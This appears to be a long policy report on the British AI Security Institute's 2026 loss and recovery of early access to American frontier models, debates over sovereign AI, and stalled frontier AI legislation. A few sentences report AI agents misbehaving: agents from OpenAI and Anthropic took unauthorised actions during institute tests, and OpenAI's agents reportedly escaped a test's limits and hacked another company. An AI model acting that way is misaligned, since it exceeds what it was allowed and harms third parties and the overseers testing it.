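Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, though neither the British nor the American official spoke on the record.

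Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico could get no comment from Anthropic, that Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and that neither outlet received an answer from the White House. The AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The senior American official said the companies should go to Washington first "because they're American companies". The official also said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern is coherent, because a model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and officials would want to repair those before more people had the tool. But that concern does not explain why a small team of British government testers posed much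 of a risk, particularly when a group of American organisations was already using Mythos 5.1.

### Which models did the institute miss?

The official told Politico that the policy "with every new frontier model" had been for American review to come first. The institute had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. Both could be true if American testers had gone first, since the request was about the order of testing and did not ban British tests.

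The order can still determine whether a British test is useful. Suppose a developer has a model ready six weeks before launch and the American review takes five. The institute then has one week to run its tests, and the developer must fix any problems they reveal in what remains of that week. If the American review takes all six weeks, the institute first sees the model when the public does. It may never see a model that is not put on general sale, such as Mythos 5.1.

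The public evidence about each model is uneven:

| Model | Released | Did the institute test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes, according to a minister |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not, but neither company has confirmed it |

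The last row comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which links the White House request to the three models the companies had launched two days before Politico's story. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation, so Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is firmly known to have missed.

Even there, the White House's role is uncertain. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and later accounts state outright that the request led it to hold back Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and the date of the request is not public. If officials asked only in late September, Anthropic had already made its choice. The company had promised at the end of June to work with the government on how it released future models, so it may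 have needed little prompting.

### October: the reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would again let American developers give the institute early access to their models. Reuters relayed the story but got no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The restored access covers unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

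Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had lacked Mythos 5.1 since the model launched, 40 days before the Telegraph's story, and it is unclear whether the institute has received it since.

The Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the only explanation with any reported evidence. The story flatters him and appeared the day before he gave a speech on AI security, so it warrants some caution. Lobbying had failed in June, but the British government was then asking for access for everyone in the country. Readmitting one team of government testers was a much smaller request, which Washington could grant without letting British companies use the models.

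The companies had reasons to want the institute back. Its tests give them free expert scrutiny, and Key noted at the time that Anthropic had cited its work with the institute on Fable when it protested against the June order. But the institute can also embarrass them. In August its testers caught OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents taking unauthorised actions during tests. No report says that either company lobbied for the October decision. Anthropic said it wanted to expand access to international partners, but that is only slight evidence that it lobbied.

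American officials may also have valued the institute's work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says the institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, with which it had tested Kimi K3. But no American official is known to have given this as the reason.

The hold may also have ended because the White House had finished securing its own systems, having described the delay as a precaution while it did so. Reuters instead saw a softer American attitude to international AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, which makes a general change in attitude less likely.

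There is no sign that Britain made a concession on AI policy in exchange for the reversal. Narayan planned to say in a 12 October speech that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

No reports of another restriction had appeared by early December 2026, so the institute has presumably resumed testing unreleased models from all three companies. Its agreements are still voluntary, and neither government appears to have published any guarantee. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in mid-November that the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted.

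### An inspector who depends on consent

The AI Security Institute cannot legally compel developers to let it test their models, so it has to ask. In September, the White House influenced their answer. No developer had publicly fallen out with the institute, but the June order had shown developers that Washington could stop them from serving foreign customers, and the institute had no comparable power over them. A polite request from the White House was therefore probably enough to sway them.

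This matters for regulation because many possible rules would rely on what testers find. If Britain required developers to fix serious flaws that the institute found before release, the rule would have no effect on a model the institute never saw. Ministers would also have less warning to pass on to banks, hospitals and power companies. The institute could still test models after release, but by then attackers could use them too.

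Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and wants governments to make testing mandatory. MPs had begun asking similar questions before the White House request became public. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). A legal duty would make it harder for developers to refuse testing, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding them to comply.

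Needing consent could also make the institute timid, because companies might not invite it to test their next model after harsh findings. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a few weeks after it published critical findings in August.

The September request showed that Washington could close off the institute's access, but it does not fit the usual pattern of bargaining, because no American official is known to have demanded anything from Britain in return for restoring access. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested on X that Britain might see American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. That would have looked like a demand if an American official had said it, but Byrne was only giving his own opinion.

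### Is the institute's expertise a form of British leverage?

Supporters of the institute can reply that the United States also needs Britain. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help, and American evaluators use Inspect, the institute's software for running tests. If the institute finds flaws that American testers miss, excluding it makes American models less safe for Americans.

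That is a good reason for Washington to keep the institute involved, but Britain would find it hard to turn it into a threat. Inspect is open-source, so Britain could not stop Americans from using it. The institute could refuse to test American models, but British ministers would then lose the information they had lobbied to recover. Its experts could also leave for American companies, which pay more than the civil service.

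Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Britain's position will get worse. After the Mythos 5.1 report, he wrote that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute for more than another two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might therefore see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal suggests that Britain had not already lost access for good, but one decision that took weeks to undo is weak evidence about the next two years.

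Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to expand work that depends less on early access to models. It could help set standards for the British companies that test and certify AI systems, an industry that already adds more than £1bn a year to the economy. It could also research ways to verify what developers are doing and to trace the actions of AI agents. They think other countries might trust its work in these areas because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

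Such work would give other governments more reasons to cooperate with Britain, but it would not fully replace early access. Testers learn what to look for by working with the newest models. The institute's staff would fall behind their American counterparts if Washington shut them out for a year or more, and Britain would then have less expertise to offer in exchange for renewed access.

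## The argument over sovereign AI, 2025 to 2026

In June and again in September 2026, British ministers had to ask Washington for access that Britain had previously had. They had been promising "sovereign AI" since January 2025. The phrase suggests AI that Britain could keep using and governing even if a foreign supplier or government objected. Ministers have used it more loosely, and MPs and think tanks disagree about how much Britain can realistically control.

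### Sovereignty as leverage

The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 refers repeatedly to sovereign AI and sovereign compute without defining either. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, complained about this in a debate on 10 March 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026). Four months earlier, researchers at the University of Cambridge had asked whether the government's approach would let Britain influence the AI systems it relies on, and answered "not yet" in ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025).

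In the March debate, Narayan, the AI minister, defined sovereignty in a technology as having enough "strategic leverage" to be sure of getting the critical inputs and meeting the state's economic and security aims. He described three stages. A country first obtains enough of the inputs, such as chips, to use the technology at all. It then buys from a wider range of suppliers so that it can bargain with them, and ultimately it makes the most critical parts itself.

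Onwurah asked whether Britain needed its own large language model. Narayan said there was no "binary answer", because nobody yet knew whether the best capabilities would stay in closed models or also appear in open-weight ones. He did say the government would invest in chips for running models, new model designs, AI for science, and "embodied" AI, which controls machines such as cars and robots.

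Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, took the same line in a speech at RUSI on 28 April. She rejected isolationism and promised to reduce "over dependencies" and gain "greater leverage over the issues that matter most", according to Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security*. RUSI reported that she also wanted to work more closely with other middle powers while keeping a deep relationship with the United States. In June she said Britain should become "a keystone in the global tech architecture" (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*).

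Onwurah told MPs that if Britain led the world in protein folding, an American company might hesitate to switch off its chatbot in Britain when the country sided with Denmark over Greenland. The reasoning is partly sound, since a supplier that needs something from its customer has more to lose from cutting it off. But Britain would have to lead in something Americans could not soon replace, and be able to withhold it. Protein folding is an awkward example because the best-known British work on it comes from Google DeepMind, which an American company owns.

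A British chip company such as Fractile might one day fit the theory better, but ministers would have to be willing to stop it selling to American customers, which could ruin a company they had paid to build up.

### What ministers have announced and what they have spent

The £500m Sovereign AI Fund buys stakes in young British AI companies and gives them time on public supercomputers. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, introduced it on 16 April at an event hosted by Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving technology. Narayan had told MPs in March that Wayve alone had raised £1.5bn that year, three times the size of the fund.

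Before the launch, the unit behind the fund had invested £8m in a drug-discovery consortium and £5m in fellowships for scientists, a total equivalent to less than 3 per cent of the £500m. The fund has since bought stakes in the chip designers Fractile and OLIX, and in October ministers pledged another £60m. In a letter to Onwurah, Narayan (2026) wrote that the fund would also let the government act as an early customer for some start-ups, because a first sale helps a young company attract private investors.

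The "£1.1bn AI sovereignty plan" that some press reports describe as separate is the AI Hardware Plan. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* presents it as following a warning from MPs in July, but DSIT published it on 8 June, under Keir Starmer's government. Besides the £750m supercomputer and the Playground Global investment fund, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* lists £120m to help British companies design and test new chips, and £45m for training.

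Little of that money had left the Treasury by early December. The largest sum known to be under contract was the £146.8m promised to three British chip companies that month. Even this money depends on the companies making hardware that meets the government's specification. Ministers had already announced up to £100m of it in November 2025, and the June plan raised that commitment to £150m.

In an open letter that September, technology executives asked for £20bn, about twelve times the combined value of the fund and the hardware plan (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, asked for a single sovereignty plan in the Autumn Budget. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point called "piecemeal funding announcements" tactical at best (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal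 state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). These groups stand to gain from more public spending on British AI, but people with less to gain share their complaint about the lack of a plan.

### Burnham's AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up the science and technology department (DSIT) and gave Narayan a seat at Cabinet meetings. In his first speech outside Downing Street, he promised to use "public procurement to back British industry", Computer Weekly reported.

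On 24 July he created an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says the taskforce will direct the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI across public services. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce's staff answer to Narayan and the head of the civil service. The AI Security Institute moved into the same central office. The Cabinet Office announced no budget for the taskforce and did not mention sovereignty.

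The government modelled its new AI taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman, who works in public affairs at the University of Oxford, and Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser, argue that the Vaccine Taskforce succeeded because it had measurable targets, a protected budget, quick ministerial approval and permission to make bets that might fail. They want the new taskforce to aim for guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament, and say it will have failed if it only gets civil servants to use Claude a little more.

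A drive for adoption could even deepen the dependence. If the taskforce persuades hundreds of public bodies to build services around American models, more of them will be exposed to the next shutdown. The taskforce could limit the damage by requiring each service to work with at least two models, one of them open-weight, but it has announced no such rule.

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, had meanwhile asked the AI minister for a sovereign AI plan in a July letter, which the government released on 19 October. The council defines sovereignty as enough influence over AI to meet national goals, capture its benefits and stay resilient under pressure (EconoTimes, *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026). It recommended first surveying what Britain already has, then developing selected capabilities at home while keeping trusted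 access to leading foreign models. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reports the council's fear that Britain would otherwise buy AI from others instead of developing its own.

### What MPs found

Parliament's main criticism came on 7 July 2026, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Science diplomacy* (2026) that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to technology. The Oxford Martin School noted that its researchers had told MPs something similar the day before. The committee's evidence included the American restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026).

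The MPs also criticised the idea of sovereignty as leverage, as Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports. The June order supports their criticism, because Britain received no exemption despite having a widely admired testing institute, Arm's headquarters and much of Google DeepMind's staff. Ministers could answer that their policy was only two months old and that leverage takes years to build. They could now add that the institute regained its access in October, though the reason is uncertain.

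The committee asked the government to state what it counts as sovereign capability in key sectors and to be "realistic about what is achievable". Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reports that the committee rejected the argument that publishing such a strategy would harm national security. In a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, the MPs wrote that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China but was "leaving UK tech companies in the dark". A company deciding whether to build a data centre or design a chip in Britain needs to know what the state intends to buy.

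Ministers still have a case for keeping some details secret. A list of the services that would fail first if American services were cut off would help an attacker and show a foreign negotiator where pressure would hurt most. But American suppliers already know what they sell to Britain, and ministers could publish their goals without the list.

Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months. The government does not appear to have published a reply by early December, perhaps partly because the department responsible no longer exists. The closest thing to a defence is Narayan's letter from April, before the committee published its findings. He wrote that public bodies choose suppliers for value for money, security and effective delivery, and that officials had begun collecting data on where technology spending is concentrated.

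### Negotiating access

*Locked in*, which the Institute for Public Policy Research released in November 2026, describes two camps in the wider debate. One would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms available. The other would spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build technology that other countries need.

The Tony Blair Institute is the best-known advocate of negotiation. Its *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns against trying to build everything at home and treating every foreign partner as a threat. The paper argues that the most advanced AI takes so much capital, talent and energy that a few developers are likely to keep their lead, and that countries that are slow to adopt it will lose influence. On this view, Britain should use the best models now and bargain for a secure place in the global system.

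Its strongest argument is about scale. The £20bn British executives asked for is less than the £22bn Microsoft pledged to spend in Britain alone over four years. A national champion with that budget could easily end up with a worse model, and British hospitals and businesses would be worse off for it.

Negotiation also costs little, but the United States could suspend a new agreement as easily as it suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal. A more modest agreement might guarantee notice before a cut-off. With 90 days' notice, a hospital could test a replacement model and move its software. American negotiators would probably want an exception for emergencies like the one they cited in June.

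### Trading data-centre sites for access

Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to offer something in return for access to American models. American developers are short of places to build, electricity and communities willing to host them. The taskforce would offer a company a site, faster planning approval and a grid connection in exchange for a contract guaranteeing British access to its best models. If Washington then restricted supply, the company would have reasons to lobby on Britain's behalf, because it would have buildings in Britain and a contract to honour.

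This improves on asking for goodwill because it gives a powerful American company a stake in the outcome. But Britain is a poor place to build data centres. Coleman and Lawrence themselves cite an estimate by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. If the American site were worth £1bn, Britain would have to offer about £190m in other benefits to match it, before asking for any guarantee.

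An export order would also override a contract. The Labour MP Emily Darlington told PoliticsHome that it was "not clear" whether American companies could act independently of their government, despite their assurances. A company might lobby hard and still have to switch off its model, as Anthropic did.

The two authors propose a separate target for computing capacity under British legal and operational control, large enough to keep critical public, scientific and security services running if foreign models become unavailable. The government already has a target of 6 gigawatts for all AI data centres. Reserving 1 per cent of that, or 60 megawatts, could power about 27,000 accelerators at the 2.2 kilowatts each that Nscale planned for Loughton. That is nearly four times the number in the public supercomputers now in service.

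### Favouring domestic suppliers

Ministers can change what the British state buys without Washington's agreement. Aleks Turobov of the Bennett School of Public Policy proposes that a rising share of public AI spending go to British companies that keep data under British control. MPs cited his work, including a suggestion that the government ringfence part of its spending, in their *Rewiring the state* report, according to the school's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026).

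Steady orders would give British suppliers the security that UKCloud lacked. The government says it spends roughly £1bn a year on computing power and storage. A quota reserving 30 per cent of that for British suppliers would be worth £300m a year, about nine times UKCloud's peak annualised sales through G-Cloud. Lenders would be far more willing to finance a British data centre if its owner could expect that sort of income.

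The main objection is that a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to its quality. *Sovereignty by design* (Feeney, 2026), a report for the think tank Re:State, instead proposes setting security and privacy requirements according to how sensitive each system is. A tax database would face strict rules whoever ran it, and a council's events page would face few. This would avoid paying more for a weak British product. But an American company could pass every security test and still have to obey an American sanctions order, so the most sensitive systems would also need a rule about foreign legal control.

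A quota would also risk a trade dispute. Britain belongs to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which limits discrimination against foreign bidders, though governments can claim exceptions for security. Officials would also have to define "British". A London software company that sends every question to Claude might qualify, even though its product would have stopped working in June if it had relied on Fable 5.

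### Pooling resources with other middle powers

IPPR concludes that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own, even after ambitious reform. It wants Britain to manage its dependence on American models by joining other middle powers that have something substantial to contribute, until together they become indispensable.

The potential members have more leverage than Britain does. Coleman and Lawrence name the Netherlands (the home of ASML), Japan and South Korea as democracies that control important points in the AI supply chain. Partners could also share the cost of projects none of them could afford alone. If five countries split a £20bn programme equally, Britain would pay £4bn. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that the Sovereign AI Fund back open-source developers across Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth.

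Such a group would still be far from self-sufficient. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every layer of AI and should not cut off valuable partnerships. Chatham House accepts that the best models and most of the compute are still in America.

Keeping the group together would be harder than finding the money. In a dispute, Washington could offer Japan or the Netherlands a private exemption, and each government would be tempted to accept before another did. Members would also compete for factories, data centres and contracts. Onwurah told MPs that a planned European Union law on cloud computing and AI might exclude British companies, so Britain's closest potential partners could be putting up barriers against British firms. She also asked whether Britain was content to share "leadership, and perhaps sovereignty" with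 its allies. With a joint model, Britain would depend on its partners' money and consent, although it could keep its own copy of the finished weights.

### How each strategy would cope with a cut-off

The strategies differ in how soon they would help and how much they would still rely on American technology. The times below are rough estimates based on how long comparable British projects have taken.

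| Strategy | Main cost to Britain | Time before it helps | American technology still underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate access | Little public money, but perhaps concessions | Months | Clouds, chips and models |
| Trade sites for access | Scarce grid capacity, perhaps subsidised power | Three years or more | Clouds, chips and models |
| Favour domestic suppliers | Higher prices for some services at first | Five to ten years | Most chips and many models |
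| Pool with middle powers | Billions of pounds, shared with partners | Five years or more | Most chips |

In a cloud cut-off, American companies would suspend the accounts of British public bodies. Onwurah warned that Washington could cause this immediately by putting British organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign people and organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. Sanctions would be a surer legal route, because there are doubts about whether export controls can be applied to online services.

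Buying from British suppliers would offer the best protection against a suspension of service, because no American parent company would have authority over a British operator's control plane. But it would protect only the systems already moved to those suppliers, and moving them would take years. Backup copies in partner countries could be available sooner, but they would help only if British officials had tested them and the host did not run them on an American cloud. A negotiated agreement would give Britain grounds to protest but would not provide replacement computing capacity. Data centres that British ministers had obtained in a compute-for-access deal would also stop serving the suspended customers.

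A chip embargo would take longer to hurt, since Britain could keep using the accelerators it already had. Compute-for-access deals might deter an embargo, because a ban on all shipments would leave American companies with half-empty data centres in Britain, but Washington could exempt those companies. The diffusion rule treated buyers differently depending on where their parent company was based, and an embargo written the same way would let Amazon expand in London while stopping British-owned operators from buying chips.

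Buying from British companies would do little against an embargo for now, since British cloud companies also buy Nvidia's chips. The inference chips the government has ordered could eventually replace some of Nvidia's, if foreign factories were still willing to make them. Only a coalition could threaten to retaliate, for instance by withholding ASML's machines or spare parts. The threat would be hard to carry out, because ASML uses American components and a shortage of chip-making equipment would eventually reduce everyone's supply of chips, including Britain's.

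If an American developer withdrew a model, an exemption agreed in advance would be the quickest remedy, provided Washington honoured it. British hosting or procurement would not restore access to that model. A coalition could prepare a substitute by training a strong open-weight model that no member could withdraw, but it would probably need American chips to do so and might not catch up with the best American models.

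Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that a business can gain "operational sovereignty" from domestic hosting, open-weight models and software that can switch between providers. He said it would still have a strategic dependence if another country still controlled the most capable models. Operational sovereignty costs much less than ending that dependence, and public bodies could start on it without waiting for a treaty, a new data centre or a British rival to Nvidia.

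## Whether the dependence has held back British regulation of frontier developers

Sovereignty involves both securing supplies and keeping Parliament free to regulate the suppliers. Labour promised in 2024 to put legal duties on frontier developers, but by December 2026 it had not done so. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the best models if it passed such a law.

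If Britain passed a strict law, developers might withhold models or investment, Washington might retaliate in trade, or the AI Security Institute might lose its early access. Ministers might also hold back from passing such a law because they expect one of these consequences, even if nobody has threatened it.

### What British law requires in December 2026

Britain has no law written specifically for frontier developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models, halt a release or compel companies to report incidents. The AI Security Institute's voluntary agreements do not fill these gaps. If the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does, the company does not have to act.

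Developers do have to obey general laws, such as those on data protection and copyright. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed at Labour's 2026 conference that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan overstated the law. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and those that copy without permission usually risk a lawsuit rather than prosecution. Developers can also easily avoid the restriction by training abroad. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Copyright law therefore imposes no safety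 duty on a developer that trains a model in California and sells it in Britain.

### The promised bill and the cyber bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but ministers have never introduced the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. Ministers later said they wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. They now want international agreement on safeguards first, through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

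The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an agreement called the "Manchester Compact" that would commit countries to human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. In the meantime, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but neither measure is legally binding.

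Some duties may come sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 12 October the government said it would look at using the bill and related rules to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

Ministers tabled a new clause soon afterwards. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. For example, if a British power company used an American model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill.

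Smith wrote her article to warn against the clause, so she had a reason to stress its widest reading. The Prime Minister's Office describes the bill more narrowly, as covering essential services, data centres and companies that manage IT for others, and does not mention AI developers. On 30 November the bill was not yet law, and the government was still planning amendments.

### Have developers withheld models from Britain?

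If a developer kept a model out of Britain and offered to release it once ministers dropped a safety rule, that would be clear evidence of leverage. A late release on its own would be much weaker evidence, since companies delay products for many reasons.

The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 26 of the models (7 per cent) reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, compared with about 41 (11 per cent) for the European Union. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay, and tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation.

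The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Tools for images, audio and live video met more difficulty than text tools. Smith cites the 7 per cent figure as evidence that regulation already delays British access. That is fair, but the delays came mostly from privacy law, and Britain had no frontier AI law whose effects GovAI could measure.

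Britain also got whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability, without delay. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in Britain, about 15 per cent. None of the four companies delayed a public release in Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. A British regulator might therefore avoid some delays by publishing clear guidance early, without weakening the rules.

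GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also highlights this result. But the Act's rules for these models had applied for only ten months of the study, and regulators could not yet enforce them. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation. The June export order supports that view.

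### Investment and trade retaliation

Evidence that investment had held back regulation would be a company refusing to go ahead with a project unless ministers dropped a frontier AI rule, and ministers then dropping it. OpenAI cited regulation when it paused Stargate UK, but it seems to have meant copyright. Electricity costs and OpenAI's own finances explain the pause at least as well. The CMA considered growth and investment when it accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft, but that decision concerned competition in cloud services, and no company is known to have threatened to leave.

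The American government has made threats more openly. On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened on Truth Social to raise tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. But he did not name Britain or mention AI safety rules, and Britain had no frontier AI bill for him to oppose. The United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal that December over wider trade complaints, which reportedly included digital regulation.

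Britain has kept other laws that American officials dislike. Its digital services tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The May 2025 trade agreement left the tax in place, and it was still in force at the end of that year.

The Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material, also remains in force despite American complaints that it restricts free speech. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Act in October 2025.

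In June 2025 Canada dropped its own digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, so American trade pressure can work on a close ally.

American pressure may have affected the AI bill even though existing British laws have survived. Repealing a law under foreign pressure means publicly backing down, whereas ministers can leave a bill unpublished without holding a vote or admitting that they have changed their minds.

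American objections to frontier AI rules are also less predictable than they were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government has actively opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI. But *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) says that by May 2026 the government was moving towards compulsory testing of its own. American officials would therefore find it harder to attack a British law just for requiring tests, though they could still object to foreigners testing American models first.

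### Could a law cost the institute its access?

British officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. A message from an American official or developer making access conditional on Britain not legislating would show that this fear had a basis in American policy.

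The White House's September request to delay British tests made the fear more realistic, but it came with no known demand about British law, and Washington reversed it in October. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing again and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the models being tested.

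The new clause in the cyber bill followed within a fortnight. The institute has since reported that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours, so the step towards legislation evidently did not end its work on American models. This only mildly tests the fear that regulation would end that work, because the clause received little publicity and was not yet law. American officials might react differently to compulsory testing.

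The officials' concern also has an explanation unrelated to America. Companies everywhere tend to speak less freely to an organisation that can fine them. In aviation, Britain deals with this by separating the investigators who study accidents from the regulator that licenses airlines. Ministers could similarly keep the institute as a technical tester and give enforcement to another body. That might not reassure every developer, since that body could still act on the institute's findings.

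The business committee sees the institute's weak position as a reason to legislate, because a company might refuse it access, whereas Reynolds sees the possible loss of access as a reason not to.

### Ministers who hold back in advance

Reynolds's BBC interview is the best public evidence that dependence has affected British policy. The minister said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Because of that risk, he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty.

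In his reported remarks, he does not say who would cut Britain off. A developer might make a commercial decision to withdraw because it found British rules too costly, or the American government might issue an export order. Constantin's account describes no threat from either. Ministers can also exaggerate an outside danger to justify a choice they prefer for other reasons.

Reynolds also argued that no country could pass such a law on its own and that competition between the United States and China was driving much of the AI race. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. These arguments are about whether a British law would work, and a minister could believe them even if Britain's access to American models were secure.

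The history of the policy also suggests that dependence does not explain everything. Conservative ministers chose a light-touch approach in 2022, when America was not restricting allies' access to AI models. Labour's promised bill was already late before the June 2026 order showed that Britain could lose access to a model overnight. Fear of another shutdown may explain why ministers resisted compulsory testing in December 2026, but it cannot explain the earlier delays. The Guardian's report about alignment with Trump is better evidence for the period before the order, though it relied on unnamed sources.

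Other parts of the government have been more willing to use the law. In September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has called for testing before release to become the norm. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

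The government seems more comfortable regulating British organisations that use AI than the American companies that develop it. A British hospital cannot leave the country to avoid an incident-reporting rule, but an American developer can withdraw its product. British inspectors also mostly cannot examine how that developer trains a model or uses it internally. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, though its American parent could move sensitive work elsewhere.

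### The European Union's binding rules

The EU also relies on American clouds, chips and models, yet its AI Act binds the same developers. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15m if that is higher.

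The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that helps companies comply. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act. All four companies have continued to sell AI services in Europe.

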